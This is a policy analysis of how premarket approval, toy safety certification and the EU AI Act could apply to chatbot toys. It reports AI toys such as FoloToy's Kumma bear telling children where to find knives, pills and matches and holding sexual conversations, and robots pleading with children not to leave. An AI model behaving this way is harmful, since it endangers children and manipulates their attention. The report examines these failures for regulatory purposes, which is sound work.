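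The bill would impose premarket control without requiring approval. The manufacturer would write the assessment itself, with no duty to file it with the state or wait for an answer. A review panel in the attorney general's office would audit toys and check compliance, but it would have no power to clear a toy for sale. The bill also doesn't require testing. A manufacturer would have to publish a plain-language summary that includes "the results of any testing", so it would have to disclose any faults its tests found but could avoid this by not testing.

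Another clause shows how hard it is to write rules for open-ended use. It would require the toy to enter a "safe mode", for example by shutting down or changing the subject, when it received "potentially harmful, unknown, or prohibited inputs". Language models constantly receive sentences that are new to them. The bill does not define "unknown" narrowly enough to exclude these sentences, and a toy that treated them all as unknown would hardly speak.

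The bill had a committee hearing on March 3, 2026. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) page for the bill lists the Consumer Federation of America in favor and TechNet, a technology industry group, against. The legislature had recorded no vote by June 30, the day before the act would have taken effect, and the bill has not become law.

### What each regime would ask of a talking bear

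| Regime | What the maker would submit | What would count as passing | What a new chatbot model would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Test conversations in bulk and studies of children playing with the bear | Officials find enough evidence that the bear is safe | A new review, unless an approved plan covers the change |
| Clearance | A comparison with a talking toy already on sale | Officials find the bear as safe as that toy | A new comparison, if the change could significantly affect safety |
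| Approved change plan | A list of planned changes, with tests and minimum scores | Officials accept the plan along with the bear | Nothing, if the plan lists the change and the new version passes |
| License for the model's developer | Nothing, because the developer would apply | Officials license the developer | Possibly a review of the model, but not of the bear |
| Maryland's bill | Nothing, though the maker would publish a safety summary | No official would decide | A new assessment by the maker, if the change is significant |

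The first talking bear would have difficulty getting clearance. An ordinary teddy bear might have the same intended use, but it could not serve as the predicate because a chatbot raises new safety questions. Once officials had allowed one talking toy onto the market, competitors could cite it as their predicate. If that first toy had been Kumma as FoloToy sold it in 2025, the category would have started with a very low safety standard.

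Full approval would require officials to decide what counts as safe enough. The FDA can accept serious side effects in a cancer drug because the drug may save the patient. A toy offers much less in return for its risks, so officials would need to decide how many bad conversations in a million they could tolerate, and how bad. They might reasonably allow no failures on a set of questions about knives, matches and sex, and set a maximum rate for lesser faults in bulk tests. They would also have to keep their questions secret and change them often, since a company could otherwise train its toy to pass. The FDA already guards against this problem by expecting makers to test a medical AI model on data not used in training.

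For toys, a regulator should approve the finished product rather than license the model's developer. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, was dangerous because it combined an OpenAI model with a plush body, FoloToy's guardrails and a very young audience. Curio also listed OpenAI among its suppliers, but its toy rocket did much better in the same tests. The FDA generally requires an application from the company that finishes a device, not from the makers of its components. Under that rule, FoloToy would have had to prove that its bear was safe, even though it did not build the model.

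Updates would probably cause the most trouble. A change plan might let a toymaker tighten a filter, or move to a newer version of the same model once that version had passed the original tests. Such a plan could hardly have covered FoloToy's switch from OpenAI's model to a chatbot from Coze, or the web page that let Kumma's owners choose a model for themselves. Toymakers would have to ask their suppliers for a fixed version of the model that would not change without notice. If officials had to review every significant change, repairs would also be delayed unless the plan or the law made an exception for them. For example, a 90-day wait would have held up fixes to Kumma after PIRG published its findings, without protecting anyone.

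The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that the review panel would need four employees, including two technologists, at about $407,700 in the first year. Two technologists, working roughly 4,000 hours a year between them, could review three toys a year at the FDA's average review time for full approval, or about 200 at its average for clearance. Toys may be quicker to review than medical devices such as heart valves, but a state that wanted full approval would need many more people than Maryland planned to hire.

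### Whether to move the weight to monitoring

Sharkey thinks the FDA should shift emphasis and resources from approval before sale to continuous monitoring afterwards, and that AI makes the shift more urgent. Regulators already learn much about drugs only after approval, and AI products can also change after release. She considers even the change plan still mainly a tool for review before sale. She would keep that review for high-risk devices, and she wants makers to report new evidence of risk to the agency or face lawsuits.

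She gives the example of fracking, which extracts gas by cracking rock with fluid and whose dangers were at first too uncertain for good rules. She cites the legal scholar Thomas Merrill, who thinks the US did better by trying it first than Europe did by holding back, because many of the feared harms never happened.

An obvious objection is that without premarket approval, nobody makes the company produce evidence. A toymaker earns nothing by discovering that its bear talks about sex after forty minutes, and may prefer not to know. Sharkey accepts much of this. She writes that approval produces information because it requires makers to run trials and hand over the data, and she cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg's argument that reliable knowledge about a drug is itself a valuable innovation. But she again argues that lawsuits can fill the gap.

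Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed Sharkey's essay for Jotwell in 2025, found its approach useful as a temporary measure but worried that developers would take it as permission to "break things and pay damages later". Lawsuits also require a harm that a court can measure, and a child's attachment to a bear is hard to measure. Sharkey gives an example of how waiting can help an early seller. The genetic testing company 23andMe built a large private database while the FDA was slow to regulate such tests. The agency ordered the company to stop marketing them in 2013 and allowed some back on the market in 2017, but by then 23andMe had an advantage that later rivals might struggle to match. AI toys collect children's conversations, so an early seller could gain a similar lead.

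Approval also makes monitoring easier to enforce. The FDA describes an approved application as, in effect, a private license, and it can require periodic reports as a condition of approval. A regulator without premarket approval has to find the sellers first, which is hard when a toy bear ships from abroad, and it has less to take away from a company that doesn't report.

The case for premarket approval of chatbot toys is strongest where the evidence is easy to collect. A requirement to submit a few thousand test conversations, some of them an hour long, would very likely have stopped Kumma in 2025 and the Contixo cat in 2026. It would have done much less about rare failures or models that change after approval, where Sharkey's argument is strongest. A private laboratory could review the conversations instead of a public official, as laboratories already test for lead and small parts, if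 someone could write a standard for it to apply.

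## Certification against safety standards for toys and children's products

Certification lets a maker sell a toy that meets published requirements without waiting for an official to approve it. However, a certificate covers only the hazards those requirements address.

The EU and the US both have many precise safety requirements for a toy bear's body but almost none for its conversation, although one general clause in EU law may cover what the bear says.

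### What EU law requires of a toy

Toys sold in the EU today fall under the 2009 directive, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace on August 1, 2030. Shops may keep selling toys that entered the market under the directive before that date, so most talking bears sold in Europe this decade will probably have to meet only the directive's rules. Both laws have the same basic structure.

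Every toy must meet a general safety requirement and particular requirements for physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. Many of the particular requirements are exact. Under the new regulation, for example, a kilogram of dry toy material may release no more than 2 milligrams of lead, and a toy may not run on more than 24 volts.

The general requirement is much broader. A toy must not put anyone's health or safety at risk when children use it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee, and this holds for as long as people can be expected to use it. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, lawmakers included this requirement because some toys may present hazards that no particular requirement covers.

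The EU's toy safety regulation sets no particular requirements for chatbots, because it leaves AI hazards to the EU AI Act. One recital, which is not binding by itself, says that makers should consider health risks from digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health, where appropriate. The nearest binding text is Article 25 of the regulation, which requires the maker of a toy covered by the AI Act to take account of children's particular vulnerabilities when assessing hazards.

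Two of the particular requirements come close to covering what a toy says to a child, but neither quite does. One limits how loudly a toy may speak. The other, listed among requirements about electric shock and overheating, requires a toy with an electronic control system to operate safely even when the system malfunctions or fails. But a toy bear that tells a child how to light a match is not malfunctioning in the usual sense, because it is built to compose answers.

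Computer games and similar leisure software do not count as toys under the regulation, so none of these rules apply to a chatbot on a parent's phone, though they do apply to the same chatbot inside a plush bear.

### How a maker chooses between self-assessment and an outside examiner

The maker starts with a safety assessment under Article 25. The assessment lists the hazards the toy may present and estimates how much children would be exposed to them. The maker must update it whenever relevant new information appears and keep it with the toy's technical file for ten years.

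Under Article 26, a maker that has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements uses internal production control, known as Module A. It compiles the technical file, controls its own production and declares on its own responsibility that the toy complies. Most ordinary toys can use this procedure, because the EN 71 series of European standards covers matters such as small parts, flammability and the release of chemicals.

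In four situations the maker must instead go to a notified body for an EU-type examination, known as Module B:

- no harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements;
- such standards exist, but the maker has not followed them or has followed them only in part;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction that affects the toy;
- the maker itself thinks the toy needs an outside check.

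The notified body studies the technical file, usually tests a sample, and either issues a certificate or gives its reasons for refusing one. The manufacturer must then ensure that its toys match the certified type. The notified body must review the certificate at least every five years, and sooner if necessary, for example after a change of components.

The maker chooses and usually pays the notified body, which gives the examiner some reason to be lenient. To counter this, the regulation lets a maker apply to only one body at a time, requires bodies to tell each other about refusals, and prohibits tying examiners' pay to results. However, the body may publish its evaluation report only if the maker agrees, so parents will rarely learn what an examiner asked a talking toy.

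When the European standards organizations refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate one, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. A maker that follows specifications covering all the relevant requirements can assess its own toy without an outside examination, as it can with harmonised standards. The regulation reserves such specifications for exceptional cases.

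### Must a notified body examine what the bear says?

No published harmonised standard for toys covers conversation. The two relevant passages suggest different answers about whether the maker of a chatbot bear must therefore have it examined by an outside body.

Article 26 allows self-assessment only if standards cover all the relevant safety requirements "identified in the safety assessment". A careful maker of an AI toy would list harmful answers as a hazard under the general safety requirement, find no standard for them and go to a notified body. But recital 69, which explains this rule, says that self-assessment is adequate when standards cover all the *particular* safety requirements. No particular requirement deals with AI, so on this reading an AI teddy bear that meets the EN 71 standards and the standard for electric toys does not need to go to a notified body.

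The article seems to prevail over the recital. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the regulation defines the essential safety requirements as both the general safety requirement and the particular ones. Elsewhere in the binding text, lawmakers wrote "particular safety requirements" when they meant only those. It would also be odd to require makers to consider children's vulnerabilities to AI in the safety assessment and then let them ignore the result when choosing the procedure.

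This reading would not send every toy to a notified body, because the article refers only to requirements that the assessment has identified as relevant. A wooden train whose known hazards all fall under EN 71 could still use Module A, even if, as toymakers could object, no standard can cover everything a general duty might include. A better objection is that lawmakers deliberately left AI hazards to the AI Act and did not want two examinations of the same chatbot. The AI Act's high-risk class depends partly on whether product law requires an outside assessment, so the two laws do interact.

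The maker of a talking teddy bear writes the safety assessment, so in practice it decides first whether the toy needs an outside examination. If it leaves the bear's conversation out of the assessment, it can certify the toy without one, and nobody will challenge that choice unless a national authority later asks for the file. Makers that take the hazard seriously are therefore more likely to go through an examination than those that don't.

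Even a compulsory examination might not be thorough. Where the maker has not followed a standard, the notified body has to check that the maker's own solution meets the essential requirements, and it may run whatever tests it considers appropriate. One permitted form of examination covers only the documents and requires no sample of the toy, so in principle a body could certify a talking toy without testing what it says. Notified bodies must have staff with suitable expertise for each kind of toy they assess, but an organization that has spent decades testing paint and seams may have nobody who knows how to test a language model.

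EU law provides more clearly for outside checks on cybersecurity. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on digital products, internet-connected toys that speak or film need a third-party assessment unless the maker has applied recognized standards or certification schemes. That could stop a stranger from hacking a talking bear's microphone, but it would not affect what the bear says.

### Laboratories and certificates in the United States

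US law has no general safety requirement like the EU's that a maker must certify a toy against. The maker certifies only that the toy meets each federal safety rule that applies to it, so the certificate does not cover hazards that have no rule.

The main rule for toys is ASTM F963, a standard written by committees of companies, consumer groups and technical experts at ASTM International, a private organization. Congress made it mandatory in the 2008 reform, and revised versions normally become law without a new act of Congress. For the 2023 version, the CPSC published a rule that would take effect on April 20, 2024 unless someone filed a significant adverse comment by February 20, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Update of the ASTM standard for toys* (2024). The rule also updated the criteria for laboratories that test to the standard.

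ASTM International's *Standard Consumer Safety Specification for Toy Safety* (F963) states in its scope that it covers hazards the public may not readily recognize, in normal use or after reasonably foreseeable abuse, and that it "does not purport to cover every conceivable hazard" of a toy. The public may not readily recognize hazards in a chatbot's answers, since a parent in a shop cannot hear them, but F963 has no test for those answers.

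Once an accepted laboratory has tested samples against F963 and the other federal rules, the maker or importer issues a children's product certificate. The certificate lists the toy, the rules it meets, the company responsible, the person who keeps the test records, and when and where the toy was made and tested. Since July 8, 2026, importers have had to file the certificate data electronically before most shipments enter the country. The filing adds no new tests, but it lets the agency identify suspicious shipments sooner.

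The maker has to test again at regular intervals, usually at least once a year, and after any material change, meaning one that the maker knows, or should know, could affect whether the toy meets the applicable rules. New paint or a new supplier for a teddy bear's plastic eyes is a material change. Replacing the bear's chatbot doesn't count as one on the basis of what the bear says, because no applicable rule covers that. FoloToy therefore would not have needed new laboratory tests of what its bear Kumma says when it switched the toy from OpenAI's model to a chatbot from Coze.

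EU law treats changes more strictly, at least for a toy with a type-examination certificate. The maker must get the notified body's approval for any modification that may affect the toy's compliance with the essential safety requirements. This rule would apply to a new chatbot if the certificate already covered the toy's conversations.

The new regulation also covers digital changes to toys already sold. Someone who substantially modifies a toy and puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties, but a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. FoloToy planned for owners to switch AI models by giving them a web page for choosing one, so an owner who does this does not become a manufacturer. FoloToy would remain responsible for the bear's safety throughout its foreseeable period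 of use, whichever model the owner picked.

### Where the Commission's authority stops

The CPSC could in theory write its own rule on what toys say, or accept one from ASTM. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman (2026), told toymakers in February that it would do neither. He said that the agency's mission had always concerned physical injury, that it was "not a content regulator", and that expanding into other kinds of harm would be novel and might exceed the limits Congress had set.

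The statute defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", which neither mentions mental illness nor excludes it. But the agency has followed its narrower reading for decades, and its staff work mainly on burns, falls and poisons. If it started to judge which conversations were fit for children, toymakers could sue, arguing that it had exceeded its authority and violated their freedom of speech.

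Feldman also excluded physical harm that a product's "physical characteristics or operation" did not proximately cause. Suppose a toy explains how to light a match, as the GoLabs panda did in PIRG's tests, and a four-year-old follows the instructions and gets burned. The burn is a physical injury, and talking is arguably part of how the toy operates. But the child struck the match that caused the burn, so the company's lawyer would say the toy's operation was not the proximate cause. Elsewhere in the speech, Feldman said the agency had sufficient authority over unreasonable risks of physical injury from AI toys, but he did not say whether that authority covers a burn like this one. The agency clearly has authority over a battery that overheats inside the same panda.

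Feldman added that the agency had so far found no evidence that AI in toys had injured children. This would be expected even if the toys were moderately dangerous, because they are new and few children own them. The agency's surveillance also relies heavily on emergency room records, and a nurse would probably record the burn under matches without learning that the toy panda was involved.

The table follows one chatbot bear through both systems.

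| Check | EU | US | Does it reach the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, seams, chemicals, battery | Particular requirements, usually tested to harmonised standards | F963 and other federal limits, tested by an accepted laboratory | No |
| Sound | Limits on loudness | Limits on loudness | Only the volume |
| Cybersecurity | Outside assessment unless the maker applies recognized standards or schemes, under a separate law | None under toy law | No, though it helps protect the child's recordings |
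| Analysis of all hazards | Required in the safety assessment | Not required for the certificate | In the EU, if the maker lists it |
| Outside examiner | Notified body, where standards leave a relevant requirement uncovered | Laboratory, for each applicable rule | Disputed in the EU, no in the US |
| Switch to a new chatbot | The maker updates its assessment, and the notified body must approve the change if its certificate covers the conversation | Retesting only if the change could affect an applicable rule | Partly in the EU, no in the US |

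### How well certification works for ordinary toys

Certification has a mixed record even for hazards that laboratories know how to test. According to the recitals of the new regulation, the Commission's evaluation found the 2009 directive relevant and generally effective in protecting children. It also found that the rules on harmful chemicals had weaknesses and that many non-compliant and unsafe toys remained on the EU market.

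In 2024, toys accounted for about 15% of alerts on Safety Gate, the system European authorities use to warn each other about dangerous non-food products. Only cosmetics had a larger share. The figure for toys is high partly because authorities check them more often than many other products. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on ten online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80% of them failed EU safety requirements. The association's members compete with those sellers, and the sample was not meant to represent all toys on sale, so the result can't be applied to toys in European homes generally. Even so, the failure rate is high, given that every toy should have carried a CE mark backed by evidence.

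Most of these failures probably come from sellers who ignored the system. A company that ships cheap toys directly from another continent may print a CE mark without doing any tests, and it has little to fear from an authority that cannot reach it. Both the EU and the US are trying to stop such toys at the border. Under the new EU regulation, each toy model will need a digital product passport, an online record of its compliance data. Customs officers will release an imported toy only after an automatic check confirms that its passport reference matches a central registry. The check shows that the paperwork exists, but under the regulation, passing it does not prove that the toy complies.

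False paperwork is harder to catch. Feldman said that the CPSC was withdrawing accreditation from Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified test reports, and that Chinese goods made up a third of the consumer imports the agency oversees but more than three quarters of the violations it found. The agency targets Chinese shipments, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a US certificate depends on the honesty of a laboratory, often in the same country as the factory, that the maker chooses and pays.

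Some toys pass every test and are still dangerous. The EU's lawmakers wrote that, in specific cases, new toys had put children at risk despite meeting all the particular requirements. They responded by making sure that national authorities could act against such toys after sale.

An AI toy could fail in any of these ways. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, is most worrying as an example of the last, because an honest maker using an honest laboratory could have certified its fur, eyes and battery in 2025 and still sold a bear that held the same conversations. Better border checks would not prevent this, and better enforcement of the present standards would mainly make chatbot toys physically safer.

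### Why a standard needs a repeatable test

A company that follows harmonised standards can sell a toy across the EU without third-party approval, so it needs to know before production whether the toy will pass. Different laboratories also need to reach the same result, or manufacturers will choose the most lenient one. The new EU regulation requires notified bodies to describe their procedures so that others can reproduce them.

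Certifying a chatbot toy is difficult because its test results depend partly on chance. Suppose a standard requires a laboratory to ask a chatbot teddy bear 100 questions and fail it for a single bad answer. If the bear answers badly 1% of the time, its chance of passing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If two laboratories test the same bear, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 46%. A maker whose bear failed could have it retested until it passed.

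More questions and a less strict threshold largely solve this. With 1,000 questions and a limit of 20 bad answers, the same bear would pass more than 99% of the time, while a bear that answers badly 4% of the time would almost always fail. Laboratories would rarely disagree except about bears with a true rate close to 2%. However, the standard would openly permit some bad answers. A committee might accept that for rude remarks or wrong facts, but it could hardly publish a 2% tolerance for sexually explicit answers. For the worst answers, it would need zero tolerance and a very large number of questions, which would add to the cost of testing.

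Certification also requires deciding what counts as a bad answer. According to Daily Voice, the GoLabs panda's explanation of matches began, "Lighting a match is simple, but it's important to do it safely". A grader looking for safety advice might pass that reply, while one looking for instructions would fail it. A standard would need written rules for such cases and a check that graders, whether people or programs, apply them the same way. Testing laboratories have dealt with similar problems, such as when panels of people judge smells, but the toy standards leave little to a tester's opinion.

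The third difficulty is that anyone can buy a standard and read its test questions, whereas an approving authority can keep its questions secret. Publishing a pull test does no harm, because a toymaker can prepare a bear for it only by sewing the eye on more firmly. With a chatbot, a toymaker could pass by blocking only the listed questions. The standard could instead describe how to write, vary and score questions, and laboratories could generate new ones for each test. Results would then differ somewhat between laboratories, so the committee would have to require enough questions to keep the differences small.

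A committee could solve all of these problems, but it would need years. It could make progress sooner by regulating the toy's design. Guardrails weaken in long conversations, so a standard could require a toy to end a session or clear its memory after, say, fifteen minutes. A laboratory could check that with a clock and get the same result every time. Other rules could require an age setting that the owner cannot skip, prohibit a toy from objecting when a child wants to leave, or bar the owner from switching to a model the maker has not tested. Miko 3's short memory shows that such limits are technically easy.

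Design rules address the causes of bad answers but do not measure the answers themselves, so a toy could satisfy every rule and still tell a child where to find the knives. A sensible standard would combine these rules with a test in which the toy must answer a large, changing set of questions about the most dangerous subjects without a single bad answer. A company would probably still object to a session limit, because a toy that keeps no memory of the child beyond fifteen minutes is less appealing as a companion. Some parents might prefer that in a toy for three-year-olds.

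### Standards for AI toys in preparation

F963 has changed repeatedly, but so far in response to physical hazards. After the 2023 version appeared, the Toy Association's *ASTM International Publishes Revised F963 Toy Standard* listed the subjects under discussion for the next one, including noise, batteries, ride-on toys and beads that swell in water. Staff and members of the Toy Association, the US industry's trade body, lead the working groups. The industry's engineers know how factories cut corners, so its influence is not necessarily bad, but it makes the groups less likely to propose a strict rule on conversation by AI toys.

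The *Safety of toys* series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) includes a comparison of the main international, European and US toy standards on mechanical and physical properties. ISO is now revising that comparison.

ASTM has gone further with connected products in general. *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard* announced that its guide F3463 now includes advice on artificial intelligence. Travis Norton, a member of the committee, said that companies should assess the safety of consumer products that use AI before selling them. An ASTM guide offers information and options, while a specification such as F963 sets requirements that a product must meet. A toymaker could therefore use F3463 to organize its own assessment, but a laboratory could not fail a toy under it.

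In *AI in Toys* (2026), the Toy Association said in March that it was also developing "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines" with member companies and outside lawyers. Voluntary guidelines could help companies that want to behave well but have never built a chatbot. They would not bind sellers outside the association, and sellers like those that shipped uncertified toys to the marketplaces in the European tests seldom join trade associations.

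Revising F963 would be a quicker way to get a binding US standard, because a revised version can become law without Congress. In the Toy Fair speech, Feldman invited the industry to set standards for AI toys through the F963 committee, but asked for standards consistent with the agency's reading of its statute. That reading would allow a rule on overheating processors, and perhaps one on toys that explain how to light matches. It would leave little room for a rule on sexual conversation or on robots that plead with a child to stay. For those hazards, either Congress would have to widen the agency's mandate or another body would have to write and enforce the standard.

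Large retailers can act sooner. Giella reports that Amazon told PIRG it requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys in its store and to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Amazon has not explained how it decides, and Rachel Franz of Fairplay asked it to make the process transparent and involve child development experts. According to Fairplay, the toys Amazon removed included some from Curio, whose toy rocket had kept to its limits on weapons in PIRG's 2025 tests, but Amazon missed a few other AI toys. Without published criteria, a toymaker with a safer product cannot know what it would have to prove to get that product back on sale.

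## How the EU AI Act classifies AI in toys and other consumer products

EU toy law leaves AI hazards to the AI Act, whose requirements for the maker of a toy such as a talking bear depend on whether the toy's chatbot is a high-risk AI system. If it is, the maker must manage its risks, test it, document it and put it through a conformity assessment before sale. Otherwise, the maker must comply with a few bans and tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the conversations.

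### The two conditions

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. Annex III covers particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system connected with one of those products is high-risk only if it meets both of these conditions:

- the component condition: the AI system is a safety component of a product that a listed law covers, or is itself such a product;
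- the assessment condition: that law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A part of a product now qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

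The maker largely controls whether its AI has a safety function, because it sets the intended purpose in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. It has less control over the effects of a failure, which can also make the AI a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a household gas appliance. An AI system that adjusts the flame to save fuel has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or fill the room with carbon monoxide. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill.

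The old definition already included both routes. Lawmakers thought it was too vague and could make the high-risk class broader than the risks justified, so they added that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

As a result, most consumer products with AI fall outside the high-risk class. The Commission expects this to be true of most AI in thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions. It makes an exception for designs in which a failure could hurt someone, citing smart door locks and the child locks on appliances as examples.

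### Why self-assessment does not remove the classification

The Commission was due to publish guidelines on high-risk AI by February 2, 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The draft came out on May 19 and was open for comment until July 23. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by the autumn, so what the draft says about toys could still change. The guidelines will not bind courts even when final, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

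The most disputed part of the draft concerns the assessment condition, which seems at first to exclude many toys. A maker that has followed harmonised standards covering all of a toy's relevant safety requirements assesses its own toy. On a literal reading, the law does not require a third party to assess that toy, so no AI in it could be high-risk.

The Commission rejects this reading. In its view, an AI system's risk class depends on whether the product law imposes extra scrutiny before sale, either by requiring an outside examiner or by requiring makers who don't use one to follow harmonised standards. A maker's choice between these procedures cannot change the risk class. In *Artificial intelligence*, the law firm Osborne Clarke calls this an expansive interpretation that may cover substantially more products than a straightforward reading of the Act would.

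The Commission's position has good support for toys. Recital 15 of the European Union's toy regulation states that a maker's choice of procedure should not affect the high-risk classification. The Omnibus also supports this reading. It allows makers of products containing high-risk AI to keep using self-assessment if they also apply standards covering the AI Act's requirements. That rule would be unnecessary if self-assessment took a product out of the high-risk class.

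On this reading, every toy meets the assessment condition, so its classification depends on whether the AI is a safety component. A toy bear with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment, but under the Omnibus a product does not meet the assessment condition if it needs an outside check only for something like radio interference.

### Four products put through the test

| Product | Is the AI a safety component? | Does the assessment condition hold? | Result |
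|---|---|---|---|
| Music recommender in a connected toy | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Not high-risk |
| Chatbot bear | Probably, because a bad answer could endanger a child | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Probably high-risk |
| Moving robot whose AI avoids collisions | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's reading | High-risk |
| The same chatbot as an app, with no toy | No, because there is no toy for it to be part of | No | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) |

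The Commission gives the example of a music recommender. Its purpose is entertainment, and the Commission thinks a malfunction would not endanger anyone's health, safety or property.

The toy robot that steers around toddlers is almost as easy to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person comes near as a clear case of a safety function, and the toy's system does the same job on a smaller scale. It could count as a safety component even if the maker says it is only there for smoother driving. The Commission gives the example of lane assistance in cars, which can be a safety component even when sold as a comfort feature, because sudden steering could cause a crash. The maker of a very light robot could still argue that a bump from it endangers nobody. That argument would fail if the maker had also advertised the robot as safe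 around babies because it avoids them, since the feature would then have a safety function.

A toy bear with a chatbot is hard to classify, and the Commission's draft doesn't mention one. Three points support treating the chatbot as a safety component. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures, along with gradual declines in performance and errors caused by input the designers did not foresee. It also counts harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma serious enough to disrupt a person's ordinary activities. Finally, it says authorities should consider how much influence the AI has over a hazard, and a bear that tells a four-year-old where the matches are and how to strike one has a good deal of influence.

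The maker could counter that a chatbot answering a question about matches is working as designed, so nothing has failed. This argument is weaker if the maker programmed the bear to refuse such questions, because the answer is then a failure by the maker's own standard. But the argument would favor a maker that had set no guardrails, which can't be what lawmakers intended.

A better counterargument is that the amended Act covers AI whose failure "would" endanger people, whereas the Commission's draft, which predates the Omnibus, says "could". A toy that tells a child how to light matches may not meet the amended wording, because the child still has to find the matches and follow the instructions before anyone gets burned. The Commission also says that a theoretical possibility is not enough. Its treatment of music recommenders helps the maker a little too. A recommender could play a song with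 explicit lyrics to a toddler, yet the Commission sees no danger to health there, which suggests that unsuitable words alone don't count. Still, a song does not answer a child's questions about knives or carry on a sexual conversation for an hour, as FoloToy's bear Kumma did in 2025.

A national authority that followed the draft would probably classify a bear like Kumma as high-risk, mainly because of its answers about knives, pills and matches. The sexual conversations would be harder to use as grounds, because the authority would have to show that they could seriously harm a child's mental health. A robot that pleads with a child not to leave would be the hardest to classify as high-risk, because it is doing what its designers wanted, so neither a safety function nor a failure is involved.

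The toy bear could also be classed as high-risk because of its filter. Many chatbots have a second AI system that reads each reply and blocks dangerous ones. If the maker says the filter is there to protect children from harm, the filter has a safety function. The draft's examples of such functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm. The high-risk duties would then apply to the filter, and to the chatbot only if its own failure were dangerous. A cautious maker therefore has an incentive to say that the filter is there to keep replies tasteful rather than to protect children.

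The Act defines an AI system broadly enough that a whole toy bear with a chatbot could arguably be one. The bear would then be an AI system that is "itself a product" under toy law, and nobody would need to ask whether the chatbot is a safety component. But recital 15 of the toy regulation mentions only toys with AI "as safety components", and this reading would make almost every toy with a chatbot high-risk, however harmless its answers.

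### The bear and the app

Leisure software does not count as a toy, so Article 6(1) would not apply if FoloToy put Kumma's chatbot into a phone app with a cartoon bear on the screen. A child could have the same conversation with the app, word for word, if it used the same instructions, voice and language model.

The exclusion is narrow. Electronic equipment designed for children that has play value of its own can be a toy, so a bear-shaped tablet with the chatbot installed might qualify. The Commission also says that Article 6(1) applies to AI sold separately from a product, as an add-on, an update or a remote service. A company that sold a silent plush bear and offered its voice as a download would therefore still be covered, and would have to drop the plush bear to avoid Article 6(1).

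An app could also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists emotion recognition. An app that infers a child's mood from the sound of her voice would be covered from December 2, 2027, with or without a toy. Ordinary conversation and companionship are not on the list. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the areas already there, and play is not one of them, so covering an app that only offers conversation or companionship would probably take new legislation.

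Three reasons support the distinction between the bear and the app. First, Article 6(1) builds on product laws that already cover manufacturers and importers and use CE marks and notified bodies, while most apps have no such system. Second, a rule for apps would need to separate those for children from the general chatbots that adults use, whereas a plush bear's shape shows whom it is for. Third, the toy's physical form may itself matter. A three-year-old can take a bear to bed and talk to it without an adult unlocking anything, and Fairplay argues that young children may trust a toy as they trust a parent.

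The first reason explains how the distinction between toys and apps came about but doesn't justify it. The second is a practical problem that regulators can solve, since they already decide whom a product is for by looking at its design and advertising, and an app with a cartoon bear and a bedtime mode for three-year-olds would clearly be for children. The third is the most serious, but nobody has shown that children come to more harm from a chatbot in a bear than from the same chatbot on a tablet. Even if they do, that would be a reason for stricter rules for the bear, not for leaving the app out. The distinction makes sense for physical hazards such as loose eyes and hot batteries, which an app doesn't have, but it is hard to defend when the hazard is a chatbot telling a child where to find matches.

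EU lawmakers have already written an AI rule that applies regardless of the device. The Omnibus added a ban, in force since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards where such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Lawmakers listed refusal training, output controls and content filters among the possible safeguards. A similar rule for products aimed at children could prohibit selling a chatbot that foreseeably and repeatedly explains to them how to light matches, whether they use it through a toy bear or a phone. PIRG's tests are the kind of evidence that such a rule would need.

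### What a high-risk toy needs before sale

If the bear's chatbot is high-risk and the bear carries FoloToy's name, FoloToy takes on the duties of the chatbot's provider, even though another company built the model. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act list the requirements the system must meet.

The first requirement is risk management. FoloToy would have to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It would have to consider specifically whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. It would also have to test the bear against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This suits a chatbot better than anything in toy law because the result is a rate rather than a pass or fail. The Act leaves FoloToy to propose the threshold. If it chose one dangerous answer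 in 10,000 conversations, it would need about 30,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer to support that limit.

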